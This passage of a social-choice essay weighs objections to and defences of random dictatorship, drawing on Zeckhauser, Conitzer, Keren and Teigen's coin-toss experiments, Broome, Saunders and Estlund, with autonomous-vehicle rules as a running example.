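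Premise 4 is harder to establish because an option in the middle of everyone's ranking may not be a good compromise, as Zeckhauser's second example shows. If B is worth 0.6 to voter 1 and 0.35 to voter 2, both would do better with a lottery that has a 62 per cent chance of A and a 38 per cent chance of C, which is worth 0.62 to voter 1 and 0.38 to voter 2. If B is instead worth 0.7 to voter 1, no lottery between A and C is better than B for both voters.

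His test is to add up the two voters' utilities for each option, on the same scale from 0 to 1. An efficient outcome that is not dictatorial gives no chance to the option with the lowest total. A and C each total 1, while B totals 0.95 in the first case and 1.05 in the second. A voting rule could apply this test only if people reported honestly how strongly they felt, and Zeckhauser's impossibility result means that no such rule can guarantee success. But Premise 4 requires only a rule that would find the compromise in the case at hand.

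The same arithmetic creates a problem for premise 3. Suppose there are two united sides, one favouring A and the other C, each side's favourite is the other's least favourite, and B is the only other option. If B's total is above 1, some lottery that includes B is better for both sides than the draw. The draw is then inefficient, and people can object to it ex ante. If B's total is below 1, both sides would prefer some gamble between A and C to the certainty of B, though perhaps not at the draw's odds. A critic who insists on B in that case wants to protect people from a risk they would willingly take.

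So when the compromise is a good one, the objection from momentous decisions is largely Zeckhauser's original complaint that the draw is inefficient. The word "momentous" can add that the inefficiency matters more when the loss is large. The economist Thomas Schelling made a similar point in a letter Zeckhauser quotes: "Small departures are of small interest, large departures are of large interest." If B is worth 0.9 to each of two voters, the draw leaves each of them 0.4 worse off on average. If B is worth 0.51, they are only 0.01 worse off, and an equal chance of deciding might well be worth that much.

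A defender of premise 2 can reply that people have to live with results, not the chances they once had. Even people who judge a lottery ex ante, by the chances it gives, want protection from the worst result. Zeckhauser imagined future citizens who all face the same lottery over how well their lives will go. They would agree in advance that the lucky should pay the unlucky. Such insurance can soften a one-sided result after the draw when the loss is financial. It works less well when one side believes the adopted rule is morally wrong, and then a milder outcome may be the only protection available.

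### Four senses of "momentous"

A decision can be momentous because the stakes are high, it affects many people, it is irreversible, or it settles many issues at once. A decision can have one of these features without the others, and they support different parts of the argument.

High stakes support premise 3, because the worse an outcome is, the stronger the reason not to impose it on anyone when a compromise was available. But high stakes don't show that a compromise exists, and they also strengthen the case for giving a minority some chance of winning. A group that is certain to lose under majority rule has a stronger complaint when the issue is life and death than when it is the color of a town hall.

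**The number of people affected** doesn't change a minority's chance of deciding the outcome under random dictatorship. A 30 per cent minority has a 30 per cent chance, whether the group has ten members or ten million. However, a large group is less able to avoid the draw by agreement. Two voters who both like B can sign a contract to adopt it, but ten million strangers can't negotiate one, so they are likely to miss out on a compromise if the voting rule doesn't select it. That lends some support to premise 5.

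**Irreversibility** supports premise 2. Suppose a society holds a new draw for each of ten decisions. A 30 per cent minority can expect to win three and has only about a 3 per cent chance of losing them all. It is reasonable to judge each draw by its chances because the luck will largely even out. But if a single draw settles a matter for good, the minority has a 70 per cent chance of a permanent loss that nothing later will make up for. Majority rule would make that loss certain, however, so irreversibility is more a reason to look for a compromise or keep the decision open than to prefer a majority vote.

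**Settling many issues at once** is the sense closest to Zeckhauser's, and it supports premise 4. In a footnote, he combined two local questions, whether Smith or Jones should be mayor and whether to build a new high school, into one decision with four possible outcomes. Suppose two equal-sized groups disagree about both. Group 1 wants Smith and the school, and cares mainly about the school. Group 2 wants Jones and no school, and cares mainly about the mayor. Each group gets a utility of 0.8 from winning the issue it cares about more and 0.2 from winning the other.

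| Outcome | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and the school | 1 | 0 |
| Jones and the school | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Smith and no school | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Jones and no school | 0 | 1 |

Neither question has a compromise on its own, but the two together have a very good one. If Jones becomes mayor and the town builds the school, both groups get 0.8. A single draw for the whole package can't produce this result, because the drawn voter gets their first choice on both questions. Such a draw is worth only 0.5 to each group. A separate draw for each question is also worth 0.5 to each group, but it cuts each group's chance of losing on both from one half to one quarter.

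Majority rule can also fail Zeckhauser's demand that the total outcome reflect everyone's participation. If group 1 had 51 per cent of the voters and the town held a separate majority vote on each question, group 1 would win both, and group 2 would get its worst outcome overall. A town that worried about permanent minorities would do better to draw a separate ballot for each question. Zeckhauser's concern about grand decisions is therefore an objection to letting one draw, or one unchanging majority, decide everything.

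People probably call the decision about autonomous vehicles momentous because lives depend on it. But these high stakes don't support premises 2 and 4. A critic would also have to show that the choice is hard to reverse and that there is a set of rules most people could accept.

### Leaving "too much to chance"

Feffer and colleagues cite both of Gibbard's papers for the complaint that drawing a ballot leaves "too much to chance". The phrase comes from the earlier paper, in which Gibbard proved his theorem about voting without chance. He argued there that if a voting rule breaks ties by chance, its outcomes are really lotteries and one has to study them as lotteries, which he did in the 1977 paper. The complaint about chance was a brief remark, and it could mean either that the draw is too risky or that it is unfair.

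If the complaint is about risk, the voters' utilities already account for it. A cautious voter gives a sure compromise a higher utility than a bold voter does, so dislike of risk makes the draw look worse whenever a compromise exists. With only two options, attitudes to risk explain very little. Members of the majority prefer a majority vote because they are sure to win it, and even the most cautious members of the minority prefer the draw because it is their only chance.

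A society may also worry about a risk that hardly affects any one voter's calculations. If one voter in a million would choose something disastrous, the draw has a one-in-a-million chance of adopting it, whereas a majority vote would reject it. For a large enough disaster, that could be a decisive reason to restrict the options or use a rule that reduces the risk, even if everybody considered the draw perfectly fair.

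The unfairness complaint is that luck is the wrong kind of reason for one side to win. It applies even when the stakes are trivial and nobody minds the gamble, and reducing the risk does not answer it. For example, in Amar's plan for a legislature, a hundred separate draws would leave each party with close to its share of the seats, but someone who thinks luck should not decide elections could still object to every draw.

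*A deterministic electoral system satisfying Arrow's four conditions* (2025) reports from personal experience that most voters strongly dislike random dictatorship, and suggests two reasons. Voters cannot check that the official really drew a ballot at random, and they dislike giving minorities a chance of being represented. The paper considers the first reason partly justified, because someone could discard an unwelcome result and draw again, but finds the second unreasonable. This is one person's impression, not a survey, but it does show that some people who say they dislike a lottery may be objecting to the people it could help.

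*Mechanisms that play a game, not toss a coin* offers a technical solution to distrust of the draw. Each of the *n* voters submits a whole number with their ballot, and the remainder after dividing the sum of these numbers by *n* determines whose ballot counts. If just one voter picks a number from 0 to *n* − 1 at random, and the others choose theirs independently, every remainder is equally likely, so a suspicious voter can make the draw fair without relying on any official. The method is no longer strategy-proof, but it has an equilibrium in which at least two voters pick their numbers at random and everyone votes honestly. The other objections remain, because one voter still decides for everybody.

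### Conscription lotteries

Societies sometimes use chance because the stakes are high. In December 1969, the United States government drew birthdays from a glass container to decide the order in which it would draft young men during the Vietnam War. Since being drafted could lead to a man's death, choosing some men over others on grounds such as wealth, education or connections looks like favouritism, while a lottery treats them all alike. The fact that a decision is a matter of life and death therefore does not by itself rule out leaving it to chance.

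Critics of random dictatorship can answer that a conscription lottery distributes a burden without giving anyone authority over others. The government has already decided to raise an army and on what terms, and the lottery only determines who will serve. Under random dictatorship, the losers have to live by rules that another person chose. They might accept bad luck and still object to being ruled by that person's preferences. Juries are a closer comparison because the people drawn do exercise judgment, but jurors have to hear the evidence, apply the law and reach a decision together.

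This answer is weaker when no compromise is possible. If two sides want incompatible things, one of them has to lose, and that burden can't be divided. Conscription lotteries depend on a similar condition. If an army could manage with every young man serving for a few weeks, it would be hard to justify picking some of them by lot to serve for two years.

A conscription lottery gives each eligible man the same chance of having to serve. Random dictatorship gives each voter the same chance of deciding, but not the same chance of losing. In a contest between two options, a member of a 30 per cent minority has a 70 per cent chance of losing, while a member of the majority has a 30 per cent chance. To give everyone an equal risk of losing, the society would have to toss a coin between the two sides, regardless of their sizes. A defender of random dictatorship therefore can't rely on the comparison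 with conscription alone, and has to explain why an equal chance of deciding is the right kind of equality.

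## Conitzer and the judgement of a stranger

Feffer et al. took their remark about trusting colleagues more than strangers from a paper about environmental harms. Conitzer and his co-authors were discussing whose advice a person might want, which does little to show that a stranger's binding decision is unfair. A better objection is that nobody can ask the drawn voter for reasons. Experiments also show that many people dislike leaving serious decisions to chance, although few of them involve a drawn voter.

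### Exchange rates between harms

Conitzer, Brill and Freeman (2015), in *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs*, proposed a system for setting society-wide exchange rates between harms. Most people agree that burning gasoline and filling landfills are both bad, but there is no agreed figure for how many bags of trash are as bad as one gallon of gasoline. Such a figure would help governments set taxes on harmful activities and stop people working at cross purposes. Suppose one person could easily produce less trash but worries more about gasoline, while another could easily use less gasoline but worries more about trash. Neither acts, although both might prefer that they both did.

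We can settle some of these rates by measurement. If two activities do harm only by emitting carbon dioxide, we can just compare how much each emits. In most cases, though, Conitzer and colleagues doubted that there was an objectively correct number. They suggested that people could vote on the rate, with the median (the middle vote) chosen.

They then asked whether everybody needs the same number. Clearing an acre of the Amazon may not be exactly as bad as clearing an acre of forest near Istanbul, and two countries may want different policies. The relevant community could also be a social network. Someone might want to know what their friends think about a tradeoff because they trust their friends' ethical judgement but have "far less confidence in random members of the population". The system could then recommend the median of the friends' votes.

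Conitzer and colleagues thought this made most sense when the numbers guide individuals rather than set national or international policy. They also warned that local numbers would probably bring back some of the inefficiency that common numbers were supposed to prevent. They did not discuss random dictatorship.

### From advice to authority

Feffer and colleagues applied the remark to a drawn voter. In their version the friends became "colleagues" and ethical judgement became "preferences". Their conclusion that the draw may be procedurally unfair needs at least three further claims, which they did not state:

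1. What is true of advice is also true of binding decisions.
2. Random dictatorship puts people in the hands of strangers in a way that other voting rules do not.
3. A procedure is unfair if it gives power to someone in whom the people affected have little confidence.

The first claim has some merit, since trust matters more when people cannot ignore what they are told. But a person can choose whose advice to take without imposing that choice on others, whereas a vehicle's rules affect everyone around it. If each vehicle followed the median view of its owner's friends, a pedestrian stepping into the road would be subject to the views of a stranger's friends.

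The second claim is doubtful because majorities also consist of strangers. Conitzer and colleagues compared a person's friends with the population at large, not one voter with many. Their remark therefore counts just as much against a popular vote. A minority that loses every contested case under majority rule is certain to live by strangers' preferences.

The third claim is false as it stands. A defendant might have far more confidence in an old friend than in an unknown judge, but having the friend preside over the trial would be unfair to the other side. People trust their friends partly because friends share their values and partly because friends take their side, and the second is a good reason not to let friends make binding decisions.

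Feffer and colleagues also cited the 2015 paper to argue that participation requires context and locality, which a worldwide survey of moral dilemmas loses. This second point is closer to what Conitzer and colleagues had in mind, and it is a reason for countries to set their own vehicle rules, which they could do by holding separate draws.

People who are uneasy about a stranger's decision may still have a sound complaint. They may fear that the randomly chosen voter will judge badly, object that nobody can hold that voter to account, or dislike being at a stranger's mercy. These complaints need different answers, and only some of the complaints concern fairness.

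### Competence

A drawn voter may be wrong about facts, such as how often a sudden swerve injures passengers. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that a large group of strangers can do much better than one on such questions. Suppose that 101 voters face a yes-or-no question and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right. A drawn voter will be right 60 per cent of the time, and the majority about 98 per cent. If each voter has only a 40 per cent chance, a drawn voter will be right 40 per cent of the time, and the majority about 2 per cent. Pooling votes helps when people are more often right than wrong and do not all make the same mistakes.

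Better information would narrow the gap. Conitzer and colleagues expected most participants to know about only some of the activities, and considered having experts teach voters the key facts before a vote. With random dictatorship, a society could instead draw the voter first and brief that one person thoroughly.

Moral competence is harder to assess. The friends in the 2015 paper were supposed to give a tradeoff that the person asking would find ethically appropriate. Low confidence in a stranger may then mean only that one expects to disagree with them. In that case, members of the majority will have more confidence in a majority vote and members of the minority in the draw, because those rules give them their best chances of winning. The vote is meant to settle their disagreement, so the disagreement alone cannot show that one way of settling it is unfair.

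Competence is mainly about the quality of the result, because a perfectly fair procedure can produce a foolish decision. But it becomes a matter of fairness when a society could easily have informed the decision-maker and didn't. Similarly, a patient has a legitimate complaint against a doctor who guesses, even if the guess is right.

### Accountability

An ordinary voter doesn't have to explain their ballot, and secrecy protects them from threats and bribes. This seems acceptable because a single vote rarely decides anything. An official who decides for everyone usually has to give reasons, and others can challenge the decision or remove the official. The drawn voter also decides for everyone, but keeps an ordinary voter's secrecy. This complaint does concern fairness, because people who must live under a rule can reasonably ask why it is the rule, and the draw explains only why this voter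 got to decide.

Courts take this seriously even when the stakes are modest. Keren and Teigen (2010) recount in *Decisions by coin toss* that Michigan's Supreme Court reprimanded a judge for tossing a coin to decide where two girls in a custody dispute would spend Christmas. A New York judge was censured for using a coin to choose between 20 and 30 days in jail. His critics objected to how he had chosen the sentence and did not claim that the sentence itself was wrong.

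A drawn voter has an advantage over a coin because a voter can have reasons, and an official could ask the voter to publish them. But other people could then reward or punish the voter, and a nervous voter might choose what was easy to defend over what they believed was right. Random dictatorship encourages honesty only as long as voters care about the outcome and not about how others will treat them for their ballot. Publishing the reasons anonymously would reduce the pressure, but then nobody could question the voter about them.

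A majority vote does not supply reasons either, since people may vote the same way for different reasons. But the losers do learn that more people wanted the other option. Whether that is a better answer than "you had the same chance as everyone else" depends on what counts as an equal say. Under either rule, the government that chose the procedure remains answerable for it and for the options it allowed.

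### Limits on eligible ballots

Restricting the options would rule out the worst choices a stranger might make. A government could, for example, forbid vehicle rules that depend on a victim's gender and hold the draw among the remaining rules.

The way officials exclude a forbidden option affects each voter's chance of deciding. Suppose that 5 per cent of voters favour such an option. If officials discard their ballots, those voters lose their chance of deciding, and a 30 per cent minority's chance rises to about 31.6 per cent (30/95). If officials instead let everyone choose from the permitted options, each voter keeps the same chance and still has no reason to lie.

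But somebody has to set the limits. If the majority sets them, it can forbid everything the minority wants, and the draw then amounts to majority rule. If experts set them, the demand for accountability shifts to the experts, though they can publish their reasons and answer questions. Conitzer and colleagues saw a similar danger in their own system, where whoever decides how to divide a question into parts can change the result. In their example, two of three voters think a unit of gasoline is as bad as three units of trash. If the voters instead assess gasoline's effects on global warming and energy dependence separately, the medians add up to only two units of trash.

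Limits on what the drawn voter may choose are easiest to defend when they are narrow and people on both sides of the main dispute accept them. They make a disastrous result less likely, but the voter still chooses among the permitted options without having to explain why.

### Coin tosses in matters of life and death

People who reject a procedure are less likely to comply with its results, so acceptance matters in practice even though disliking a procedure does not make it unfair. Widespread dislike may also be a sign of a real fault that people find hard to put into words.

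Keren and Teigen ran ten experiments on decisions by chance, mostly with Dutch students. In their main scenario, a car accident has left a 69-year-old woman and a 32-year-old man in critical condition, and the hospital has only one free intensive care unit. The man caused the accident but has longer to live. Some participants judged whether the arguments for saving each person were equally strong. Others chose whom to save, with the option of tossing a coin. The researchers used the same design for other dilemmas.

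| Decision | Judged the arguments equally strong | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Which accident victim gets intensive care | 59.0% | 17.2% |
| Which patient gets a kidney | 52.6% | 26.3% |
| Whose name comes first on an article | 42.2% | 30.2% |
| Whether to see a play or a concert | 42.3% | 51.9% |

For the two medical decisions, far fewer people chose the coin than thought the arguments were balanced. The differences for the other two decisions were not statistically significant. High stakes therefore seem to make people more reluctant to use chance, even when they think neither side has the better argument.

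Participants' views on fairness depended on how the researchers asked about it. When 45 students chose the fairest decision in the accident scenario, only 35.6 per cent picked the coin. In another experiment, the coin's average fairness rating was 2.84 on a scale from 0 to 10. Participants in a third experiment did judge the coin the fairest of four methods, but the researchers had presented all four as random. *Solve the dilemma by spinning a penny* (2020) cites that third experiment as evidence that people see coin flips as a fair way to make a decision. The experiment is better evidence that people consider a coin fairer than other ways of leaving a decision to chance.

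Keren and Teigen explain the conflicting answers by distinguishing two kinds of fairness. People regard a coin toss as a fair distribution because it gives both patients the same chance, but it falls short of what they expect from a fair process. The wording also made a large difference. Only 30 per cent of participants chose to "toss a coin", while 67 per cent chose to "use a random device" and 78 per cent chose to give both victims an equal chance. People who endorse an equal chance of deciding may therefore be less enthusiastic about drawing a ballot at random.

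One of the four random methods was to let a nurse decide, the closest of them to a drawn voter. It was preferred by 29 per cent of participants, compared with 35 per cent for the coin, but only 7 per cent put it second. Participants seem to have disagreed about whether a human decision was better than pure chance. A nurse also has medical training, which most drawn voters would lack.

Another experiment bears on the idea of trusting one's friends. When the doctor allocating a kidney had no connection with either patient, participants gave the coin an average acceptability rating of 3.73 out of 10. The average rose to 5.53 when one patient was a distant relative of the doctor, presumably because participants worried about favouritism.

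People other than students also resist leaving decisions to chance. Keren and Teigen cite a large, representative Swiss survey in which only 26 per cent of respondents accepted a lottery to decide where to put nuclear waste.

In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, including Conitzer, found more willingness to use a coin. They asked people in the United States to allocate a kidney between two patients who differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent children. About 60 participants could choose either patient or flip a coin, and they chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers, about 30 per cent. A second group of similar size had to pick a patient.

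On one question, 54 people in the group without the coin option favoured one patient and 6 favoured the other. In the group with the coin, 22 people chose the first patient, 5 chose the second, and 35 chose the coin. Forcing people to choose a patient can therefore make a preference look much firmer than it is. In a larger study with 40 comparisons each, 106 of 132 participants chose the coin at least once. No single explanation fitted everyone. Some people seemed to use it when the patients were similar, and others when both seemed deserving. McElfresh and colleagues suggest that some may have wanted to avoid a difficult decision or the responsibility for it.

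We can learn only a little about random dictatorship from these experiments. A coin flip gives two patients equal chances, whereas drawing a ballot gives each option a chance that depends on its support. A coin flip also involves no human judgement, so disliking it is different from disliking a stranger's power to decide.

### Choosing between a vote and a drawn decider

Harms, Landwehr and colleagues (2020), in *Procedural Preferences, Self-Interest, and Communication*, tested random dictatorship directly. Participants in groups of three each received a sum of money, with the three sums always totalling 24. The group could either keep this distribution or divide the money equally, giving each person 8. Before the group decided, participants chose whether to use a majority vote or let one randomly selected member decide.

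Suppose the three members have 14, 6 and 4. The two poorer members want an equal division, so a vote would leave everyone with 8. If a member drawn at random decided instead, the chance of an equal division would be two thirds. The draw would be worth an average of 10 to the richest member, about 7.3 to the member with 6 and about 6.7 to the member with 4. Self-interested participants in the majority should therefore choose the vote, and those in the minority should choose the draw.

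Participants followed their self-interest more often when they knew everyone's starting sum than when they knew only their own. But a substantial share consistently preferred majority voting, even when it was likely to cost them money. Support for voting was strongest when participants knew all the sums and could discuss the choice in an online chat. This suggests that many people value majority voting for its own sake, and that discussion makes them value it more. We can't tell from these results whether they thought the draw was unfair or simply regarded voting as the normal way to decide.

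Self-interest mattered more in the experiment reported in *Flip a coin or vote?* (Hoffmann and Renes 2021). Groups of three decided whether to carry out a project that would benefit some members and harm others. Each participant chose between two decision methods, and the computer applied the choice of one randomly selected member, so random dictatorship determined the method. A coin toss was one of the methods on offer. Participants preferred having some influence to flipping a coin, whether or not they liked the project. Yet they would choose complete randomness over methods that were arguably fairer and more efficient if it improved their own chances.

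In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) let laboratory groups choose their own voting rules, with options beyond simple majority and unanimity. They took their model from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who argued that people choosing a rule weigh the trouble of reaching agreement against the harm that other people's decisions might do them. Letting one person decide takes the least trouble but offers the least protection. If Buchanan and Tullock are right, people should accept a randomly chosen decider for small matters and resist one as the stakes rise, much as Keren and Teigen's participants did with the coin.

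## Whether an equal chance of deciding is an equal say

Random dictatorship gives a 30 per cent minority a 30 per cent chance of prevailing, but once an official has drawn the ballot, that minority gets either everything or nothing. Whether people have an equal say under the rule depends on whether fairness concerns their chances before the draw or the result after it. Philosophers and economists have good arguments that chances matter, and the draw protects outnumbered voters in a way that majority rule does not. But on some accounts of democracy, people should share in the decision itself, and under random dictatorship only one person does.

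### Three kinds of equal treatment

Suppose 100 voters must choose between X and Y, and 70 want X while 30 want Y. They could take a majority vote, draw one ballot at random or toss a coin.

| Procedure | Minority's chance of prevailing | Majority's chance of prevailing | Voters who get their way, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0% | 100% | 70 |
| Drawn ballot | 30% | 70% | 58 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50 |

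Every procedure in the table treats people equally in some respect. A majority vote counts each ballot once. A coin toss gives each person the same chance of getting their way. Drawing one ballot at random gives each person the same chance of deciding, so members of the larger group are more likely to get their way.

All three procedures end in either X or Y, and one side loses completely. Zeckhauser's wish for outcomes that reflect several people's preferences is therefore no reason to choose one procedure over another. A defender of the draw has to show that a 30 per cent chance is worth something even to people who go on to lose, and that it is fairer than both zero and 50 per cent.

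### Diamond's argument for lotteries

The economist Peter Diamond (1967) argued that chances matter in themselves, in response to John Harsanyi's 1955 argument that society should rank policies by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, restate Diamond's objection with two people and two policies. One policy is worth 1 to Eva and 0 to Finn, and the other is worth the reverse. Society can adopt Eva's policy for certain or toss a coin between the two. If both people have equal weight, the total expected utility is 1 either way, so Harsanyi's criterion ranks the two options equally. Diamond thought the coin toss was fairer because it gives Finn a chance.

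If the coin comes down for Eva, Finn might repeat the argument and ask for another toss, since society is again about to adopt Eva's policy for certain. The only good answer is that he has already had his chance. Anyone who accepts Diamond's argument therefore has to accept that two identical results can differ in fairness because of how they came about. That is not a strange belief, since it is fair for someone to win a prize in an honest draw but unfair for the organiser to slip the same prize to a cousin.

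Diamond's example supports random dictatorship less than it may seem to. With one person on each side, drawing a ballot and tossing a coin are the same lottery, so the example can't show which odds are fair when the sides are unequal. It also assumes that the lottery doesn't lower expected total utility. In the case of 70 voters against 30, if everyone gets a utility of 1 from winning and 0 from losing, adopting X gives a total of 70, while the draw gives an expected total of 58. Diamond showed that fairness can decide between options with equal total utility, but a defender of the draw needs the stronger claim that fairness justifies an expected loss of 12.

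### A current defence of random dictatorship

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey go further than Diamond. Harsanyi's theorem rests on the principle that if everyone prefers A to B, society should too. They apply a similar principle to choices, which in their model can vary from one occasion to the next. If everyone would choose A more often than B, a planner acting for society must do so too. More generally, the planner must follow any unanimous agreement about how often to choose things. They prove that a planner does this exactly when the planner's choices are a weighted average of everyone's own choices, which amounts to random dictatorship with possibly unequal chances. This rule doesn't require comparing how strongly different people feel.

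Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey also argue from voting cycles. Suppose that one person ranks three options x, y, z, another ranks them z, x, y, and a third ranks them y, z, x. Two of the three people prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x, so every option loses to another. If the three people's utilities almost cancel out, adding them up will still produce a winner, but only because of a tiny difference in one person's preferences. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey think it is fairer to pick one of the three people's favourites at random.

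Their last argument bears most directly on moral disagreement. Harsanyi accepted that each person has their own view of what is good for society, which expresses their values, but his theorem produces a single ranking for everybody. A random dictatorship preserves the spread of ethical views in the population. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey write that it also gives all agents "a chance of having their preferences respected".

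The theorem supports random dictatorship less than it seems to, because its underlying principle concerns how often society picks each option, and a lottery can satisfy that principle while being worse for everyone than another option. In the first section's example of a missed compromise, neither voter would pick B out of the three options, so the planner can never pick it under this principle, even though both voters prefer B to the lottery. The theorem also gives no reason to think that a chance of being respected is a form of respect.

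### Whether a moral view gives its holder a claim

The philosopher John Broome, in *Fairness* (1990), explained why a chance might have moral value. Some reasons for giving a person a good are duties owed to that person, which Broome calls claims, and other reasons are not. Suppose a group must send one member on a mission that will probably be fatal, and one of them has the right skills. The skills are a reason to send that person, but they don't weaken that person's claim to stay alive, which is as strong as anyone else's.

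Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When several people have equal claims to something that only one can have, the claims can't be satisfied equally, but a lottery gives each person an equal chance as a partial substitute. Saunders (2008), in *The equality of lotteries*, similarly argues that lotteries are fair because they give each person an equal chance, as a surrogate for an equal claim. Broome also thinks other considerations can outweigh fairness, so the group may be right to send the skilled member even though that is unfair.

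To use this argument for random dictatorship, we need to know what voters have a claim to. Suppose Gita believes that vehicles should spare children before adults. If she is right, society has a reason to adopt her rule, but its duty is to the children. If she is wrong, society doesn't owe her the rule just because she sincerely believes in it. Her wish to see her moral view enacted is not a claim in Broome's sense in either case. The people at risk do have claims, and they include children, who don't get a ballot.

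Gita has a stronger case if she claims a part in making rules that will bind her. Society plausibly owes this to her personally, and equally to every other citizen, whatever they believe. If the claim is to decide, and only one person can decide, Broome's principle supports an equal lottery over voters, which gives expected proportional voice. But if each person had an equal claim to see their own view prevail, the same principle would favour tossing a coin between the two sides, because that gives everyone a 50 per cent chance.

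Even a claim to a part in the decision does not by itself justify a lottery. Lotteries suit goods that people can't divide, but authority over a decision looks divisible, because everyone can have a vote. A defender of the lottery has to reply that a vote is worthless to some people, since their votes never change the outcome. The argument from claims therefore depends on whether an equal vote under majority rule is a real share of power.

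### Saunders on democracy without majority rule

Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, argues that a procedure can be democratic and equal without being majoritarian. He defines democracy as appropriate responsiveness to the wishes that a group's members express, and political equality as each member having "an equal (chance of) influence" over decisions. Lottery voting, his name for random dictatorship, meets both definitions without following majority rule, the separate principle that the option with the most votes should win. He therefore thinks that people who believe in democracy and equality still need an argument for majority rule.

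Saunders adapts an example from Peter Jones, imagining a society in which three quarters are "economizers", who care only about material wealth, and one quarter are "aesthetes", who would pay more for beauty and a clean environment. They face four decisions on matters such as pollution and tree planting. Under majority rule the economizers win all four, which seems unfair. With a coin toss for each decision, the aesthetes can expect to win two, which seems too many for a quarter of the population. Under lottery voting they can expect to win one, although they still have about a 32 per cent chance of losing all four.

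He explains the odds by the purpose of democracy. Democracy means rule by the people, so it aims to respect each person as a participant in ruling. An option's support gives it some democratic standing, and more support gives it more. If the aim were instead to satisfy people equally, a coin toss would do better.

Saunders then tests six common arguments for majority rule, taken from a sceptical survey by the philosopher Mathias Risse, and finds none of them decisive. One is that majority rule lets the greatest number of people live by their own choices. Suppose that a group of five and a group of three disagree about eight decisions. If the five always win, people get their way 40 times in total, but the three never do. If each group wins in proportion to its size, five decisions to three, the total falls to 34, but all eight people get their way some of the time.

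Another argument rests on a theorem Kenneth May proved in 1952. With two options, majority rule is the only rule that always gives a definite answer, treats voters alike, treats the options alike, and lets a single extra vote break a tie. May considered only rules that do not use chance, so his theorem excludes lottery voting by assumption. Saunders adds that lottery voting is consistent with the ideas behind May's conditions, because it favours no voter and no option, and an extra vote always improves an option's chances.

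None of this shows that lottery voting is better in general, and Saunders doesn't claim that it is. He thinks it suits conflicts of interest in which no option is terrible, and that it is worth considering only where a persistent minority would otherwise be shut out. If people are in the majority on some issues and the minority on others, majority rule is fair enough and disappoints fewer people. He also concedes that the draw is easier to justify where trust is high and stakes are fairly small, as when friends choose a restaurant. Anyone who applies his argument to a momentous decision therefore has to show that a draw can be justified despite the higher stakes.

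### Objections to proportional chances

Moral philosophers have debated the same three procedures for cases in which a rescuer can save either one person or five others. John Taurek proposed tossing a coin, so that each of the six has a 50 per cent chance of survival. Thomas Scanlon replied that the additional people in the larger group could reasonably reject a procedure that gave their presence no weight, and concluded that the rescuer should save the five. Others favour a weighted lottery in which the five have a five-in-six chance of being saved.

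Scanlon's complaint against a coin toss does not apply to a weighted lottery, since every extra person improves their group's chances. He rejected weighted lotteries too, holding that once the extra people have broken the tie, nothing is left for chance to settle. In *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, Saunders (2009) argues that neither Scanlon nor another critic, Iwao Hirose, refutes the fairness of weighting the chances. Saunders later added that weighted chances are more plausible in voting than in rescues, because voters want to count in making the decision and because the majority's option need not be better. The second reason is weaker when the vote is about whom to save.

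Saunders credits the political theorist David Miller with a different objection. Suppose a debate shifts opinion from an even split to 75–25. One side seems to have won the argument, yet it could still lose the decision under lottery voting. Saunders replies with a debate that shifts opinion from 90–10 to 60–40. The minority's arguments were more persuasive, but the minority would still lose under majority rule. Under lottery voting, each side's chance of winning matches its share of opinion in both cases. Miller's objection still partly holds, because good arguments only improve a side's odds, and the side that loses the debate can still win the draw.

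Critics also worry about extremists. Clare Chambers suggested to Saunders that the draw rewards extreme demands, because a group with some chance of getting everything it wants has little reason to compromise. Saunders hopes that public voting would discourage unreasonable demands and make it easier for groups to strike deals, though it would also expose voters to the pressures that a secret ballot prevents. He would let courts strike down unjust policies chosen by the draw, as they can with those chosen by a majority.

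He also suggests a minimum level of support, perhaps 10 per cent, below which an option would have no chance. The rule would then lose its most distinctive virtue, strategy-proofness, because a voter whose favourite has 6 per cent support would do better to write down a second choice.

### Why not toss a coin?

The philosopher David Estlund raises a more basic challenge, arguing that fairness can't explain why democratic decisions deserve obedience. In *The Epistemic Dimension of Democratic Authority* (1997), he points out that when people disagree about two options, nothing could be fairer than flipping a coin. Yet he assumes that a coin flip between policies would give people no strong moral reason to obey the result. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he asks why, if fairness were what justified democracy, we shouldn't use a coin and save the cost of campaigns and elections. People would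 still have equal chances of changing the outcome, since everyone's chance would be zero.

The challenge does not apply directly to random dictatorship. Estlund describes a procedure in which citizens deliberate and then choose at random among all the options that still have any support. If three options have the support of 70, 29 and 1 per cent of citizens, each has a one in three chance of being chosen. He notes that picking a citizen at random to decide is importantly different, because it favours the more popular options. Saunders makes the related point that somebody deliberately chose the option on any ballot that is drawn.

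But Estlund's procedure is awkward for anyone who defends the draw on grounds of fairness alone. He observes that it can look even fairer than the draw, because having few supporters doesn't reduce a view's chances. To explain why a view with 70 per cent of the support should have a 70 per cent chance of winning, a defender has to appeal to something besides fairness between views, such as Saunders's idea of rule by the people. A majoritarian can then ask why, if support matters so much, the option with the most support shouldn't win.

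In Estlund's theory, a legitimate procedure must be fair, better than chance at reaching good decisions, and better at this than the alternatives. This judgement must be defensible in terms that all reasonable citizens could accept. Random dictatorship does better than chance if voters usually choose better than a coin would, but it still fails the test if majority voting does better, as it does in Condorcet's example from the previous section. Estlund does not rely on Condorcet's theorem.

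How much this matters depends on whether the question has a better answer. Saunders gives the example of two equal groups who can divide five units of benefit, three for one and two for the other. Both divisions produce the same total and leave the worse-off group with two. Neither group is mistaken in wanting the larger share, so no procedure can be better than another at finding the right answer. He thinks some moral questions are similar, because people can reasonably weigh values such as justice and mercy differently. In such cases, Estlund's standard gives little reason to reject the draw. It gives much more reason when some options are worse than others, and most people who argue about life and death believe that some are.

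### Standing as equals

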